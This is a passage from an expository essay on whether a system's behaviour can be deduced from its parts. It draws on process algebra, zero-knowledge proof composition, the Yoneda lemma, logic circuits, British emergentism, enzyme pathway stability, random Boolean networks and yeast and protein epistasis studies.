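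A less demanding comparison, failure equivalence, records what a process might refuse to do after each trace. Machines B and C might each refuse tea after a coin, but machine A never does. Bergstra, Klop and Olderog (1988), in *Readies and Failures in the Algebra of Communicating Processes*, showed that failure equivalence draws the fewest distinctions of any congruence consistent with traces that also mark deadlocks. It therefore keeps exactly the detail about a process that safe replacement requires.

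Milner presented his example as evidence that the existing theory of automata, or abstract machines, needed a stronger idea of sameness. Yodaiken (2026) disagrees in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, arguing that the two machines look alike only because Milner treated them as devices that give a yes-or-no answer about each sequence. Other automata in the same theory have richer outputs. If each drinks button had a light that came on when the button worked, machine A would show two lights after a coin and machine B would show one. An observer could then tell the machines apart without a tea drinker, by recording the lights on each machine in isolation.

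### Interchangeable in which programs?

One short piece of code sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to it, while another sets x to 2. Run alone, both leave x at 2. Either can also run alongside a third piece that sets x to 3. If the third piece runs first, x ends at 2 in both cases, and if it runs last, x ends at 3. But the third piece can also run between the two steps of the first piece, and then x goes from 1 to 3 to 4. This can't happen with the second piece because it has only one step.

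Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other in any complete program never changes whether the program finishes or what result it gives. The two pieces are contextually equivalent in a language that runs everything one step after another, but not in one where programs can run side by side and share x.

Plotkin (1977) found a subtler case in a small language with no shared memory to disturb. He wrote two programs that each test a function f, which takes two true-or-false inputs. An input may also be a calculation that never finishes, written here as "endless". Each program runs three tests:

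- f(true, endless) must give true.
- f(endless, true) must give true.
- f(false, false) must give false.

If f passes them all, the first program returns 0 and the second returns 1. Otherwise both run for ever.

In the original language, a function has to evaluate its inputs one at a time. If f starts with its first input, it never gets past the endless calculation in the second test. If it starts with its second input, it fails the first test in the same way. If it ignores both, it gives the same answer every time, so it can't pass both the first and the third test. No function written in the language passes every test, so neither program ever returns anything, and exchanging them cannot affect any larger program.

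Plotkin then added a facility for parallel computation, which lets people write a function called parallel-or. This function works on both inputs at once and returns true as soon as either turns out to be true. Parallel-or passes all three tests, so now one program returns 0 and the other returns 1, though neither program has changed. A proof that the two were interchangeable in the old language would not hold in the new one.

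Plotkin was mainly interested in mathematical descriptions that build the meaning of a program from the meanings of its parts. If two pieces of code had the same meaning in such a description, they behaved alike in every context. But the description also allowed for functions, such as parallel-or, that nobody could write in the original language. It therefore gave different meanings to some pieces of code that no program could tell apart, much as bisimulation separates machines B and C. When the language included the parallel facility, one of his descriptions matched contextual equivalence exactly.

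People can prove that two components are interchangeable only if they know which contexts are possible. The definition of a programming language specifies these contexts, but biologists have no such definition for a cell.

### Secrets that leak in parallel

Cryptographers also have to worry about contexts they did not plan for, because attackers can create them. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls, and a friend wants to convince him that they are different colours without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

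If the verifier follows the rules, he learns nothing else, because he already knew the right answer to every question. The formal definition generalises this: a proof is zero-knowledge if, when the statement is true, any verifier, even one who breaks the rules, could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without talking to the prover.

Cryptographers build larger protocols from such proofs, so they want the secrecy to hold when proofs are combined. Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that it may not. Under the original definition, secrecy can fail even when the proofs run one after another. A stronger definition, which requires secrecy even if the verifier starts with extra information, fixes this. But Goldreich and Krawczyk also constructed two protocols that each met the strongest definitions then known,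 yet leaked information when run at the same time.

A bank with two counters is a simplified example of how this can happen. The clerks share a secret book that lists a random codeword for every ten-digit number. At the first counter, the clerk names a random number and gives the vault key to any visitor who replies with the right codeword. At the second, the visitor names one number and the clerk reads out its codeword. Each counter is safe on its own, since a visitor to the first can't guess the codeword and a visitor to the second gets only a meaningless word. Visiting one counter after the other is safe too, because the first clerk picks a new number each time. But if two thieves are at the two counters at the same time, they can pass the number across, get its codeword and take the key.

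Goldreich and Krawczyk's construction needed no unproven assumptions, but it gave the prover unlimited computing power. *Composition of zero-knowledge proofs with efficient provers* reports that two copies run in parallel can also leak information when the prover has only realistic computing power, assuming that two parties can securely agree on a secret key.

Researchers designed these protocols to fail, so they do not show that ordinary ones leak. Goldreich and Krawczyk also examined some well-known proofs that people might repeat in parallel to make bluffing harder without adding rounds of messages. They showed that the usual method cannot prove the secrecy of the three-message versions unless the underlying problems are easy to solve anyway. The protocols might still be safe, because this result only limits what that method can prove.

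Canetti (2000), in *Universally Composable Security*, made a protocol's context part of the definition of security. The definition compares the protocol with an ideal version of the same task, in which a trusted party collects everyone's inputs and hands back the results. An "environment" stands for everything outside the protocol. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can cooperate with an attacker throughout. Roughly, a protocol is secure if anything an attacker can do to it could also happen to the ideal version, so that no environment can distinguish the two.

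A protocol that meets this standard stays secure in any context, so designers can analyse it once and use it as a building block. But Canetti reports in *Treading the Impossible* that many useful tasks cannot meet the standard unless the participants start with some trusted set-up, even if they can always be sure who sent each message.

### Does the Yoneda lemma settle it?

Contextual equivalence and Canetti's definition both describe a component by its relations with everything it might be combined with. The Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem of category theory, appears to support this approach in general.

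Category theorists study objects through the arrows between them. An arrow is often a map that preserves some structure, and following one arrow with another, called composition, gives a third. Suppose a rule turns every arrow ending at an object X into an arrow ending at an object Y, and respects composition. By the Yoneda lemma, the rule must be to follow each arrow with one fixed arrow from X to Y.

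Now suppose the rule matches the two sets of arrows one to one, whatever object they start from. Its reverse then gives a fixed arrow from Y back to X. The two fixed arrows undo each other, so X and Y are isomorphic, meaning they are the same in every respect that can be expressed in the category. In this sense, all of an object's relations together determine what it is.

Networks of dots joined by one-way links are an example. Each map from a single dot into a network picks out one of the network's dots, so we can use these maps to count the dots but not to tell how they are linked. Each map from a single link into the network picks out one of its links. If we have both sets of maps and know which dots each link starts and ends at, we can redraw the whole network.

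*Yoneda philosophy*, a short note based on a book by Rosiak, interprets the Yoneda lemma as meaning that understanding all of an object's relationships is enough to understand the object. It also gives a weaker version, in which a robot can find out whether X and Y are the same thing just by comparing all the ways of probing them. The lemma proves the weaker version. The stronger one follows only if identifying an object exactly amounts to understanding it, but a complete table of measured results identifies a system's behaviour exactly without explaining it.

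The lemma also gives no reason to favour relations over internal structure. A drawing of a network's dots and links determines every arrow into the network, and those arrows determine the drawing. Someone who thinks that we understand a thing by looking inside it can therefore accept the lemma and keep that view.

It would also be circular as a way to investigate something unfamiliar. To find the fixed arrow from X to Y, a mathematician applies the rule to the arrow from X to itself that changes nothing. "All relations" therefore includes the object's relation to itself, so the object has to be available as one of its own probes. A dot and a link happen to be enough probes for these networks, but finding such a small set takes further knowledge of the category.

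### Parts that determine the whole

Engineers routinely work out what a digital circuit will do from descriptions of its parts. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output. The output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1. If the gate has no memory, and nothing affects it except through those inputs, then its outputs for the four possible input combinations describe everything it can contribute to a circuit.

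Suppose four NAND gates connect two switches to a lamp. Gate 1 receives signals from both switches. Gate 2 receives signals from the first switch and gate 1, and gate 3 receives signals from the second switch and gate 1. Gate 4 receives signals from gates 2 and 3 and controls the lamp.

| First switch | Second switch | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Lamp (gate 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
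| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lamp behaves exactly like the staircase lamp. The interaction between the switches is still −2, but anyone with the wiring diagram and the four cases for a single gate can predict it without touching the switches. So even when the interaction is large, it can be possible to predict the system's behavior perfectly from its parts. A large interaction only rules out predicting that behavior by adding up the effects of changing one switch at a time.

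Components with memory need a longer description, because the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Yodaiken writes that Juris Hartmanis defined a way of connecting such machines in 1962. Each machine's next state depends on its own current state, the outputs of the machines connected to it and any input from outside. Anyone who knows these rules, the outputs for each state, the wiring and the starting states can work out step by step what the whole system will do.

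A complete description also helps with the drinks machines, even though machine B is nondeterministic and nobody can predict which drink it will select. Machine B's rules show that one possible state after a coin offers only coffee, so a tea drinker may get stuck. The traces left out this possibility, just as "x ends at 2" left out the moment at which another program could interfere.

The dispute about parts and wholes therefore depends on how much people count as isolated behaviour. If a single NAND gate on a bench starts with both inputs at 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Someone who stops there will report that neither input does anything. If they also set both inputs to 1, they will see the output change to 0 and will know what the gate does in any circuit, even though they have only tested it on its own.

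A defender of the claim can fairly object that the fourth case is itself a combination. The gate's two inputs interact, with a value of 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and testing them together shows how the gate responds to two other components at once. But the tester did not need those components, and the four cases cover every gate of that type in a chip with millions of them.

Testing every combination of inputs works for a logic gate because a gate has so few inputs. With 1,000 on-off inputs, the number of combinations would have 302 digits. Neurons in the cortex typically receive thousands of connections, and their responses also depend on timing. Nobody could record everything such a neuron does in isolation, so neuroscientists have to test a small sample and infer the rest.

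The list of inputs may also be incomplete. Two gates that share a weak power supply can affect each other without any signal passing between them, and a table of their inputs and outputs would not show this effect. Chip designers work to prevent it, but nobody has done the same for genes or neurons.

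## Can a whole be deduced from parts studied separately?

An engineer who has tested a NAND gate on a bench knows what it will do in a chip, because it does the same thing in both places. Philosophers have long argued about how much of nature is like this. Their first examples came from chemistry, and more recently they and biologists have used the enzymes in living cells.

### Forces and chemicals

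The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), distinguished two ways in which causes can act together. In one, which he called the "composition of causes", the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one force would carry a ball three metres north in a given time and another would carry it four metres east, the two together carry it to the spot it would have reached if they had acted one after the other. Someone who knows what each such cause does alone can work out the effect of any combination, including ones that nobody has tried.

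Chemicals mostly don't behave like this. Studying hydrogen and oxygen separately doesn't reveal the properties of water, and lead acetate, once known as sugar of lead, doesn't taste like lead plus vinegar. Mill thought that most of the laws that apply to each ingredient separately no longer hold when the ingredients combine, so chemists have to find out by experiment what a combination will do. He called the laws that replace them heteropathic. Even increasing a single cause can change the kind of effect it has. A certain amount of heat makes a body expand, but twice as much may melt it and three times as much may decompose it.

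Mill still regarded addition as the rule and chemistry as the exception, though the parts interact in one of his examples of addition. A stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it. If the level stays the same, he argued, each has had its full effect, as though the drain had run for half an hour and then the stream had. But a drain running alone lowers the water, which reduces the pressure and slows the drain. With the stream running too, the pressure stays up and more water drains away. Mill noticed this and dismissed it in a footnote as irrelevant to the principle, and perhaps it is.

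He was more hopeful about chemistry than this suggests. Laws that first appear in one combination may carry over unchanged to larger ones, so chemists might one day deduce complicated results from a moderate number of fairly simple combinations. One of his examples is Berthollet's rule that two dissolved salts will exchange components if one of the resulting compounds is insoluble. A chemist who knows that silver chloride is insoluble can predict, without having tried it, that mixing solutions of table salt and silver nitrate will produce a white solid. But she needs prior experience of silver chloride to make that prediction.

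### Broad's definition

Silver chloride was also a favourite example of the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. He imagined a whole, R(A, B, C), made of parts A, B and C in a relation R. All wholes with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation have certain characteristic properties, and the parts can also occur in other arrangements. The properties are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" without that form.

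The reference to other wholes makes this a demanding definition. A property is emergent only if it could not be predicted even by someone who knows how the parts are arranged in this whole and everything they do in every other arrangement. It is not enough that the property would surprise someone who had only seen the parts separately. The staircase lamp therefore has a large interaction but no emergent property, because an electrician who has worked on other circuits can predict its behaviour from the wiring diagram.

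Without the reference to other wholes, almost everything would be emergent. Broad pointed out that predicting a whole from its parts always requires knowing both what each part does alone and how the separate effects combine. If we know how much water each of two taps delivers in a minute, we still can't conclude that both together will deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is on. If one runs hot and the other cold, each may deliver as much as before, but the volume will change when the water mixes. Anyone who thinks they have predicted a whole from its parts alone is relying on a combining law that they learned from other wholes and no longer notice.

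A clock's behavior is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock can predict it from a description of the clock's construction and a general knowledge of springs and wheels. In 1925, nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride this way, even with a complete knowledge of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds. Broad accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine those properties, in the sense that combining them in the right way always produces them. But the law connecting the ingredients to the compound might be a basic law of nature that applied to nothing else, discoverable only by examining some silver chloride.

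Broad explained "even in theory" with an imaginary archangel who is perfect at mathematics and can see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry works like a clock, the archangel can predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. If compounds' properties are emergent, the archangel can do no better than a chemist. Broad didn't claim to know which was true.

### What happened to the chemical examples?

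Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate that two hydrogen atoms should bind. Physicists had developed the theory largely by studying single atoms, and Heitler and London got a chemical bond from the same equation by adding a second nucleus and a second electron. This is a combining law learned from simpler wholes, which Broad thought chemistry might lack. *Emergence and Its Place in Nature* (Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2005) defends a version of Broad's idea but notes that most people now expect quantum theory to explain both chemical bonds and the properties of compounds.

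There is still a dispute about whether the shapes of molecules can be deduced from their parts. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentioned, contain the same numbers of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms in different arrangements. In *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri points out that such compounds have the same Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy from which a quantum calculation begins. The starting equation therefore does not distinguish between them. In practice, chemists usually fix the positions of the nuclei first and then calculate what the electrons do.

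This helps Broad less than it might seem to. His definition lets people know how the parts are arranged, and chemists can calculate a great deal from the arrangement. They can also try many arrangements and see which are stable, including both acetone and propionaldehyde. But Broad also expected the archangel, in a world without emergence, to work out a compound's structure unaided. Philosophers of chemistry still disagree about whether quantum mechanics alone allows this.

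In *Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), McLaughlin traces a school of thought from Mill to Broad. Its members included George Henry Lewes, who introduced the word "emergent" in 1875. McLaughlin found no philosophical mistake in the school's position and thought that quantum mechanics had led to its fall. In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (2025), Hilbert and Sartenaer reply that philosophical criticism caused the fall. By 1926, for example, Stephen Pepper was arguing that emergent properties must either depend on the parts, and so be nothing new, or be independent of them, which leads back to dualism.

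Who ended the school is a question for historians, and the answer doesn't affect what chemists can calculate. However, one criticism that Hilbert and Sartenaer endorse is unfair to Broad. Critics complained that he gave no reason why people could know the laws of motion without observation but not the laws of chemistry. But Broad insisted that nobody could deduce how two forces combine from the law of each force alone. He was contrasting a law of combination that applies to every machine with one that might apply only to a single substance.

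### Emergence in a chain of enzymes

Boogerd and colleagues, a group of cell physiologists and philosophers, argue that Broad's definition covers two different conditions, either of which would be enough for emergence. The vertical condition is met when a property of the whole does not follow even from complete knowledge of how the parts behave inside it. Such a property would have no mechanistic explanation, and they think that no property of a biochemical network meets this condition. The horizontal condition is met when the parts' behaviour inside the whole does not follow from their behaviour in isolation or in other systems. They argue that cells sometimes meet this condition.

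Broad was vague about which other systems people could use in a deduction, but what counts as emergent depends on this. If they could use only single parts, even the weight of a heap of sand would be emergent, because they would first have to learn that weights add. If they could use systems as complex as the original or more complex, nothing would be emergent, because they could choose one that was almost identical to the original or contained it.

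Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow only simpler systems, including ones that researchers build in a laboratory or simulate on a computer. They also don't allow an experimenter to keep an enzyme in a test tube at concentrations copied from the living cell, because those concentrations are information about the whole.

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Each enzyme in a metabolic pathway converts one substance into another, which the next enzyme converts in turn. How strongly an enzyme responds to a change in its raw material depends on where it is. Suppose none of its product is present, and let K be the concentration of raw material at which it works at half its top speed. If the actual concentration is X, a 1 per cent rise makes the reaction go faster by about

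K ÷ (K + X) per cent

This sensitivity is 0.9 per cent when X is a ninth of K and 0.1 per cent when X is nine times K. K is a constant that can be measured in a test tube, but X depends on the rest of the cell. Boogerd and colleagues call features like this "component properties", meaning that they depend on both the part and the state of the whole system.

To show how this can defeat prediction, they consider a pathway with three enzymes:

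X0 → X1 → X2 → X3

Enzyme 1 makes X1 from X0, enzyme 2 makes X2 from X1, and enzyme 3 makes X3 from X2. The surroundings keep X0 and X3 at constant concentrations, while X1 and X2 can vary. If the three reactions run at rates v1, v2 and v3, then:

rate of change of X1 = v1 − v2

rate of change of X2 = v2 − v3

Boogerd and colleagues divide the pathway into two simpler systems, one where X2 stays constant and only X1 varies, and one where the roles are reversed. Each system can be stable, meaning that the varying concentration returns to its old value after a small disturbance, even if the complete pathway is unstable.

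Some invented numbers show how. Write x1 and x2 for small departures from the usual concentrations, and suppose that X2 stimulates enzyme 1:

rate of change of x1 = −x1 + 2 × x2

rate of change of x2 = x1 − x2

If x2 is held at zero, x1 shrinks back to zero, and if x1 is held at zero, x2 does the same. But if both start at 1 and can vary, x1 begins to rise. The extra X1 leads to more X2, which stimulates enzyme 1 further, and both concentrations move away from their usual values. If we replace the 2 with 0.5, the whole pathway is stable.

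In general, a pathway of this kind becomes unstable when the product of the two substances' effects on each other exceeds the product of the strengths with which they correct themselves. With the numbers above, 2 × 1 exceeds 1 × 1, so the pathway is unstable. This instability requires each substance to affect the other. When these effects are weak, the two halves are a fair guide to the whole, and Herbert Simon thought that many complex systems are like this.

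Boogerd and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanation and emergence are compatible. The behavior of the enzymes inside the cell explains everything the cell does, but biologists cannot always predict that behavior from how the enzymes behave in simpler systems.

Their own calculation casts some doubt on this. To find that the pathway is unstable, they need to know only how each reaction rate responds to each substance, and they say that experimenters can measure the necessary constants in test tubes. An experimenter could put enzyme 1 in a tube with X0, X1 and some X2, which is a simpler system by their rules, and find that X2 stimulates the enzyme. After similar measurements on the other two enzymes, and given the amounts of everything in the pathway, she could write both equations and predict the instability without assembling the pathway.

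She could not have predicted it from knowing that each half is stable. Similarly, changing only one input of the NAND gate from zero has no effect on its output. But Boogerd and colleagues claim that some properties are unpredictable from simpler systems *even in principle*, and the example of the three enzymes does not establish this.

### Surprising or emergent?

A reply in *Are self-organizing biochemical networks emergent?* (Malaterre, 2009) concerns random Boolean networks, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman invented in the 1960s as a simple model of how genes switch one another on and off. Each of a network's N nodes is either on or off, and its next state depends on the current states of K randomly chosen nodes, according to a randomly chosen rule.

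In simulations, Kauffman found that networks were orderly when each node had two or fewer inputs (K ≤ 2). Most nodes soon stopped changing, and small disturbances tended to die out. Networks with more inputs per node were less stable. He had not written this threshold into the rules, and people often described it as emergent.

Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau explained the threshold mathematically in 1986. The idea is to run two copies of a network that differ at a small fraction d of their nodes. Each node has K inputs, so the chance that at least one of its inputs differs between the copies is about K × d. When that happens, a random rule gives different outputs half the time. After one step, the copies therefore differ at a fraction of nodes equal to about

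K × d ÷ 2

The difference shrinks at each step if K is less than 2 and grows if K is more than 2. When nodes have three possible states instead of two, a random rule gives different outputs two-thirds of the time, so the threshold falls to 1.5.

The calculation assumes that the connections and rules are shuffled at every step, whereas Kauffman kept them fixed. Derrida and Pomeau also proved that shuffled and fixed networks behave increasingly alike as the number of nodes grows. Others have proved further results for fixed networks, although Malaterre notes that nobody had shown that those with more than two inputs per node remain fully chaotic in the long run.

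He concludes that the threshold is surprising rather than emergent. Since mathematicians can derive one supposedly emergent property, they may be able to derive others. Anyone who says that a property cannot be derived should prove it, and such proofs are rare.

Malaterre is right about the threshold, and surprise is poor evidence that something is impossible to deduce. But Boogerd and colleagues agree that a network's behaviour follows from what its components do inside it, so his example does not contradict their view. They ask whether components behave inside a system as their behaviour elsewhere would suggest. A Boolean network cannot test this, because each node follows the same rule everywhere by definition. His demand for a proof is a better objection to their words "even in principle". Experiments are needed to find out whether real enzymes follow the same equations in a cell as in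 a test tube.

### When is a whole just the sum of its parts?

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt used a much weaker idea of emergence, which doesn't depend on what anyone can deduce. He proposed four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties:

- It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
- It changes only in amount when someone adds or removes parts.
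- It stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and puts it back together.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

If a property fails any of these, it depends on how the parts are organised, and Wimsatt counts it as emergent.

The mass of a bag of marbles passes all four tests. We can shuffle the marbles, add more, or weigh them in two groups and add the results, and no marble makes another heavier. Mass is not a perfect aggregate at every scale, since a helium nucleus is about 0.75 per cent lighter than two protons and two neutrons are separately. But the mass of water differs by less than one part in a billion from the mass of the hydrogen and oxygen that formed it, so Mill was nearly right to say that a compound's weight always equals the sum of its elements' weights.

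The gain of a chain of amplifiers is a harder case. Suppose three amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5. Together they multiply it by 30 in any order. Treating the first two as a single amplifier with a gain of 6 still gives 30, and adding a fourth amplifier changes only the amount of gain. The gains multiply, so they don't meet the last condition if it requires ordinary addition, but they do if measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which they add.

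Real amplifiers also have a maximum output. Suppose one amplifier doubles a signal but cannot produce more than 4 volts, and another multiplies it by 5 but cannot produce more than 10. With an input of 1 volt, the doubling amplifier alone gives 2 volts and the other alone gives 5. If the doubling amplifier comes first, the chain gives 10 volts, as the product of the gains predicts. In the other order, the doubling amplifier receives 5 volts and can produce only 4. The chain's gain now depends on the order of the amplifiers, so it is not an aggregate.

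An engineer who had tested each amplifier alone over its full range could predict both results. The gain is therefore emergent in Wimsatt's sense but not in Broad's. Similarly, Boogerd and colleagues point out that the flow of material through a metabolic pathway does not increase in proportion to the concentrations of the enzymes. Adding up the enzymes' separate contributions therefore does not give the flow, but someone who knows the rate equations may still be able to calculate it.

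### Alone, in a simpler system or in place

When biologists discuss whether isolated parts explain a cell, they sometimes confuse three ways of studying a part. They can study it alone, for example by purifying an enzyme and measuring how fast it works with different amounts of raw material. They can study it in a simpler system, such as a test tube that contains a few of the enzymes in a pathway. Or they can study it in place, inside the living cell.

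Researchers can learn how a part behaves without removing it by taking measurements on living cells. If a bacterium is in a steady state, and they know what enters and leaves it and which reactions link the inputs to the outputs, they can often work out how fast individual enzymes are running. They then know what the enzymes do in that cell under those conditions, but not necessarily what they would do in another cell.

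The procedures are easy to confuse because an experimenter can physically isolate a part and still use knowledge of the whole, for example by setting concentrations to match those in a living cell.

Bruggeman, Westerhoff and Boogerd (2002), in *BioComplexity*, describe how biochemists can test whether measurements of isolated enzymes are enough to explain how a pathway works in the living cell. They purify and measure the enzymes, put them back together in a test tube and compare the result with the cell. If the two differ, something was lost during isolation, and they can look for what they need to add. When rebuilding the pathway in a test tube is too difficult, they can put the measured rates into a computer model instead.

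According to Bruggeman and colleagues, computer models have shown that test-tube measurements are enough to explain some systems in living cells. One of the models they cite, published by Bas Teusink and others in 2000, describes how yeast breaks down sugar. Its first version left out the side branches of the main pathway and did not reach the steady state seen in real yeast. A version with the branches reached one, and about half of the enzymes worked within a factor of two of the predicted rate, which is a respectable result for a deduction from parts but doesn't explain the other half.

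Bruggeman and colleagues doubt that a model of a whole bacterium built in this way would behave exactly like the bacterium. Large molecules take up about 30 per cent of the space in a cell, and this crowding makes particular molecules more likely to bind to each other than in a dilute solution. Some enzymes may also pass their product directly to the next enzyme instead of releasing it. These effects are better evidence for the horizontal condition than the three-enzyme calculation is, because they could change the rate equations. But they don't show that prediction is impossible in principle, since biochemists can recreate crowded conditions in a test tube and measure their effects.

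In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, two leading defenders of mechanistic explanation, described its usual strategy as decomposition and localisation. Scientists divide what a system does into simpler operations, then find the physical parts that carry them out. For example, biologists might divide the breakdown of sugar into a series of reactions and identify the enzyme responsible for each.

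Testing a purified enzyme shows which reactions it *can* carry out. To learn which step it performs in the cell, biologists also need to know what it receives from other enzymes and what happens to its product. Boogerd and colleagues, citing Bechtel and Richardson, describe mechanistic explanation as relying on how parts behave within the system. Its defenders therefore don't need to claim that studying parts alone, or in simpler systems, is enough. The success of mechanistic explanation in biochemistry shows that the parts explain what a cell does, but biologists learned much of what they know about those parts by studying them at work in cells.

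Studying a part inside the system may not reveal its interactions either. For example, a geneticist who deletes one gene from a living yeast cell learns only what the deletion does when the other genes are normal.

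## How well do single mutations predict combined ones?

More than 80 per cent of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. For most genes, a single deletion therefore shows little more than that the cell can survive without that gene. To learn more, geneticists can delete two genes from the same cell and compare its growth with that of cells missing only one of them.

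Geneticists have used "epistasis", their word for interaction, in two ways since the early twentieth century. William Bateson called a gene epistatic if it hid the effect of another. In Labradors, for example, one gene makes the coat black or brown, but a dog with two copies of a certain variant of a second gene is yellow either way. The statistician Ronald Fisher calculated the average effect of each gene across a population and used epistasis to mean whatever those averages didn't explain. A recent dispute about proteins depends partly on this difference.

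Yeast geneticists measure fitness, which here means growth compared with that of normal yeast. Suppose that yeast without gene A has a fitness of 0.8 and yeast without gene B has a fitness of 0.7. The product rule predicts a fitness of 0.56 for the double mutant, and subtracting this from its actual fitness gives the epistasis:

epistasis = f(AB) − f(A) × f(B)

| Actual fitness of the double mutant | Epistasis | Kind of interaction |
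|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | none |
| 0.30 | −0.26 | negative |
| 0 | −0.56 | negative (synthetic lethal) |
| 0.70 | +0.14 | positive |

Two mutations are "synthetic lethal" when they kill the cell together but neither does alone, often because each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. A positive interaction like the one in the last row can occur when both genes make parts of the same molecular machine. Losing one part breaks the machine, so losing the other does no further harm.

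### Twenty-three million double mutants

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested most of the possible pairs of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. They replaced one gene in each "query" strain with a gene for resistance to one drug, then mated the strain with thousands of others, each lacking a different gene and resistant to a second drug. Only offspring with both deletions could grow on both drugs. Robots did most of the work. The researchers measured how well each double mutant grew by the size of its colony.

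This doesn't work for essential genes, because yeast can't survive without them. For 868 of these genes, the researchers used mutant versions that fail when the yeast gets too warm. They grew the cells at an intermediate temperature, where the mutant genes worked poorly but the cells survived.

Costanzo and colleagues analysed about 23 million double mutants involving 5,416 genes. They found roughly 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, so about 4 per cent of the double mutants showed an interaction. For the other 96 per cent, multiplying the two single-mutant fitness values gave an acceptable prediction by a fairly generous standard. In most of the analyses, a pair counted as interacting only if its fitness differed from the prediction by more than 0.08 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. A double mutant with a predicted fitness of 0.56 and an actual fitness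 of 0.50 would not have counted.

The 4 per cent figure also depends on the conditions in which the yeast grew. About 1,000 genes had few interactions, and Costanzo and colleagues suggest that some of these genes' interactions would appear only in other environments or in yeast with a different genetic background.

Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as other genes, and mutations that slowed growth more on their own also tended to have more interactions. Single mutants can therefore show roughly which genes are likely to have many interactions, even if they don't show which pairs will interact.

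### What did the interactions reveal?

Costanzo and colleagues measured how well colonies grew and used the results to give each gene an interaction profile, which records how it interacts with all the other genes tested. Genes with very similar profiles (a correlation above 0.4) usually belonged to the same pathway or made parts of the same group of proteins. At correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, genes formed larger clusters that shared a broader task, such as repairing DNA. At still lower correlations, the genes in a cluster tended to make proteins found in the same compartment of the cell, such as the nucleus.

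The essential gene YJR141W had no known function. Its profile resembled those of genes that help to cut and finish the ends of messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Costanzo and colleagues then found that yeast with a faulty version of the gene cut and finished messenger RNA badly. They named the gene IPA1.

Geneticists already knew that yeast died without IPA1, but the same is true of about a thousand other genes. The final test used a single mutant, so in principle someone could have discovered the gene's function without making any double mutants. But they would have had to guess which of the cell's thousands of activities to examine, whereas the researchers used the interactions to decide where to look.

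Six other poorly understood genes had such similar profiles that Costanzo and colleagues suspected they worked together. The six had strong negative interactions with genes for making certain amino acids, which suggested that cells lacking one of the six had trouble importing those amino acids and so relied more on making their own. Follow-up experiments supported this idea. The mutants took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine, and one of the proteins that import such amino acids was in the wrong place in the cell.

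*mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on the yeast work, says that some of the work's findings "could be determined only at the network level", such as the large number of interactions among essential genes. This is true almost by definition, since counting a gene's interactions requires testing it in combination with other genes. IPA1 is better evidence that interactions matter, because researchers learned a fact about the gene itself from its interactions.

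### Are proteins simpler than they look?

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and a typical mutation replaces one amino acid with another. Many of the amino acids touch one another, so complicated interactions between mutations seem likely. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that the method of analysis produced much of the complexity in several earlier studies, which had reported extensive interactions among three or more mutations.

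The reanalysis used 20 data sets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other molecules. Each data set covered 3 to 16 positions in a protein, with between 32 and 160,000 possible combinations of mutations, and included measurements of at least 40 per cent of those combinations.

The usual method measures each mutation's effect relative to a natural protein. Park and colleagues follow Fisher and measure effects relative to the average of all the variants. An amino acid's effect is the average result across all variants that contain it, minus the overall average. A pair's effect is the average result across variants that contain both amino acids, minus the overall average and the two separate effects.

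A lamp that either of two switches can light shows how the methods differ. Counting on as 1 and off as 0, the lamp's overall average is 0.75, because it is on in three of the four settings. Its average is 0.5 when the first switch is down and 1 when that switch is up, so down has an effect of −0.25 and up has an effect of +0.25. The second switch has the same effects.

| | Both down | Only first up | Only second up | Both up |
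|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding effects measured from "both down" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adding average effects | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Effects measured from a fixed baseline give three exact predictions and one that is off by 1. With average effects, all four predictions are off by 0.25, but the squared errors sum to 0.25 instead of 1.

Researchers usually express such results as the proportion of variance explained, or R²:

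R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the mean)

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exactly right, and an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the mean. For the lamp, predictions from the average effects have an R² of 0.67, although none of them is exactly right.

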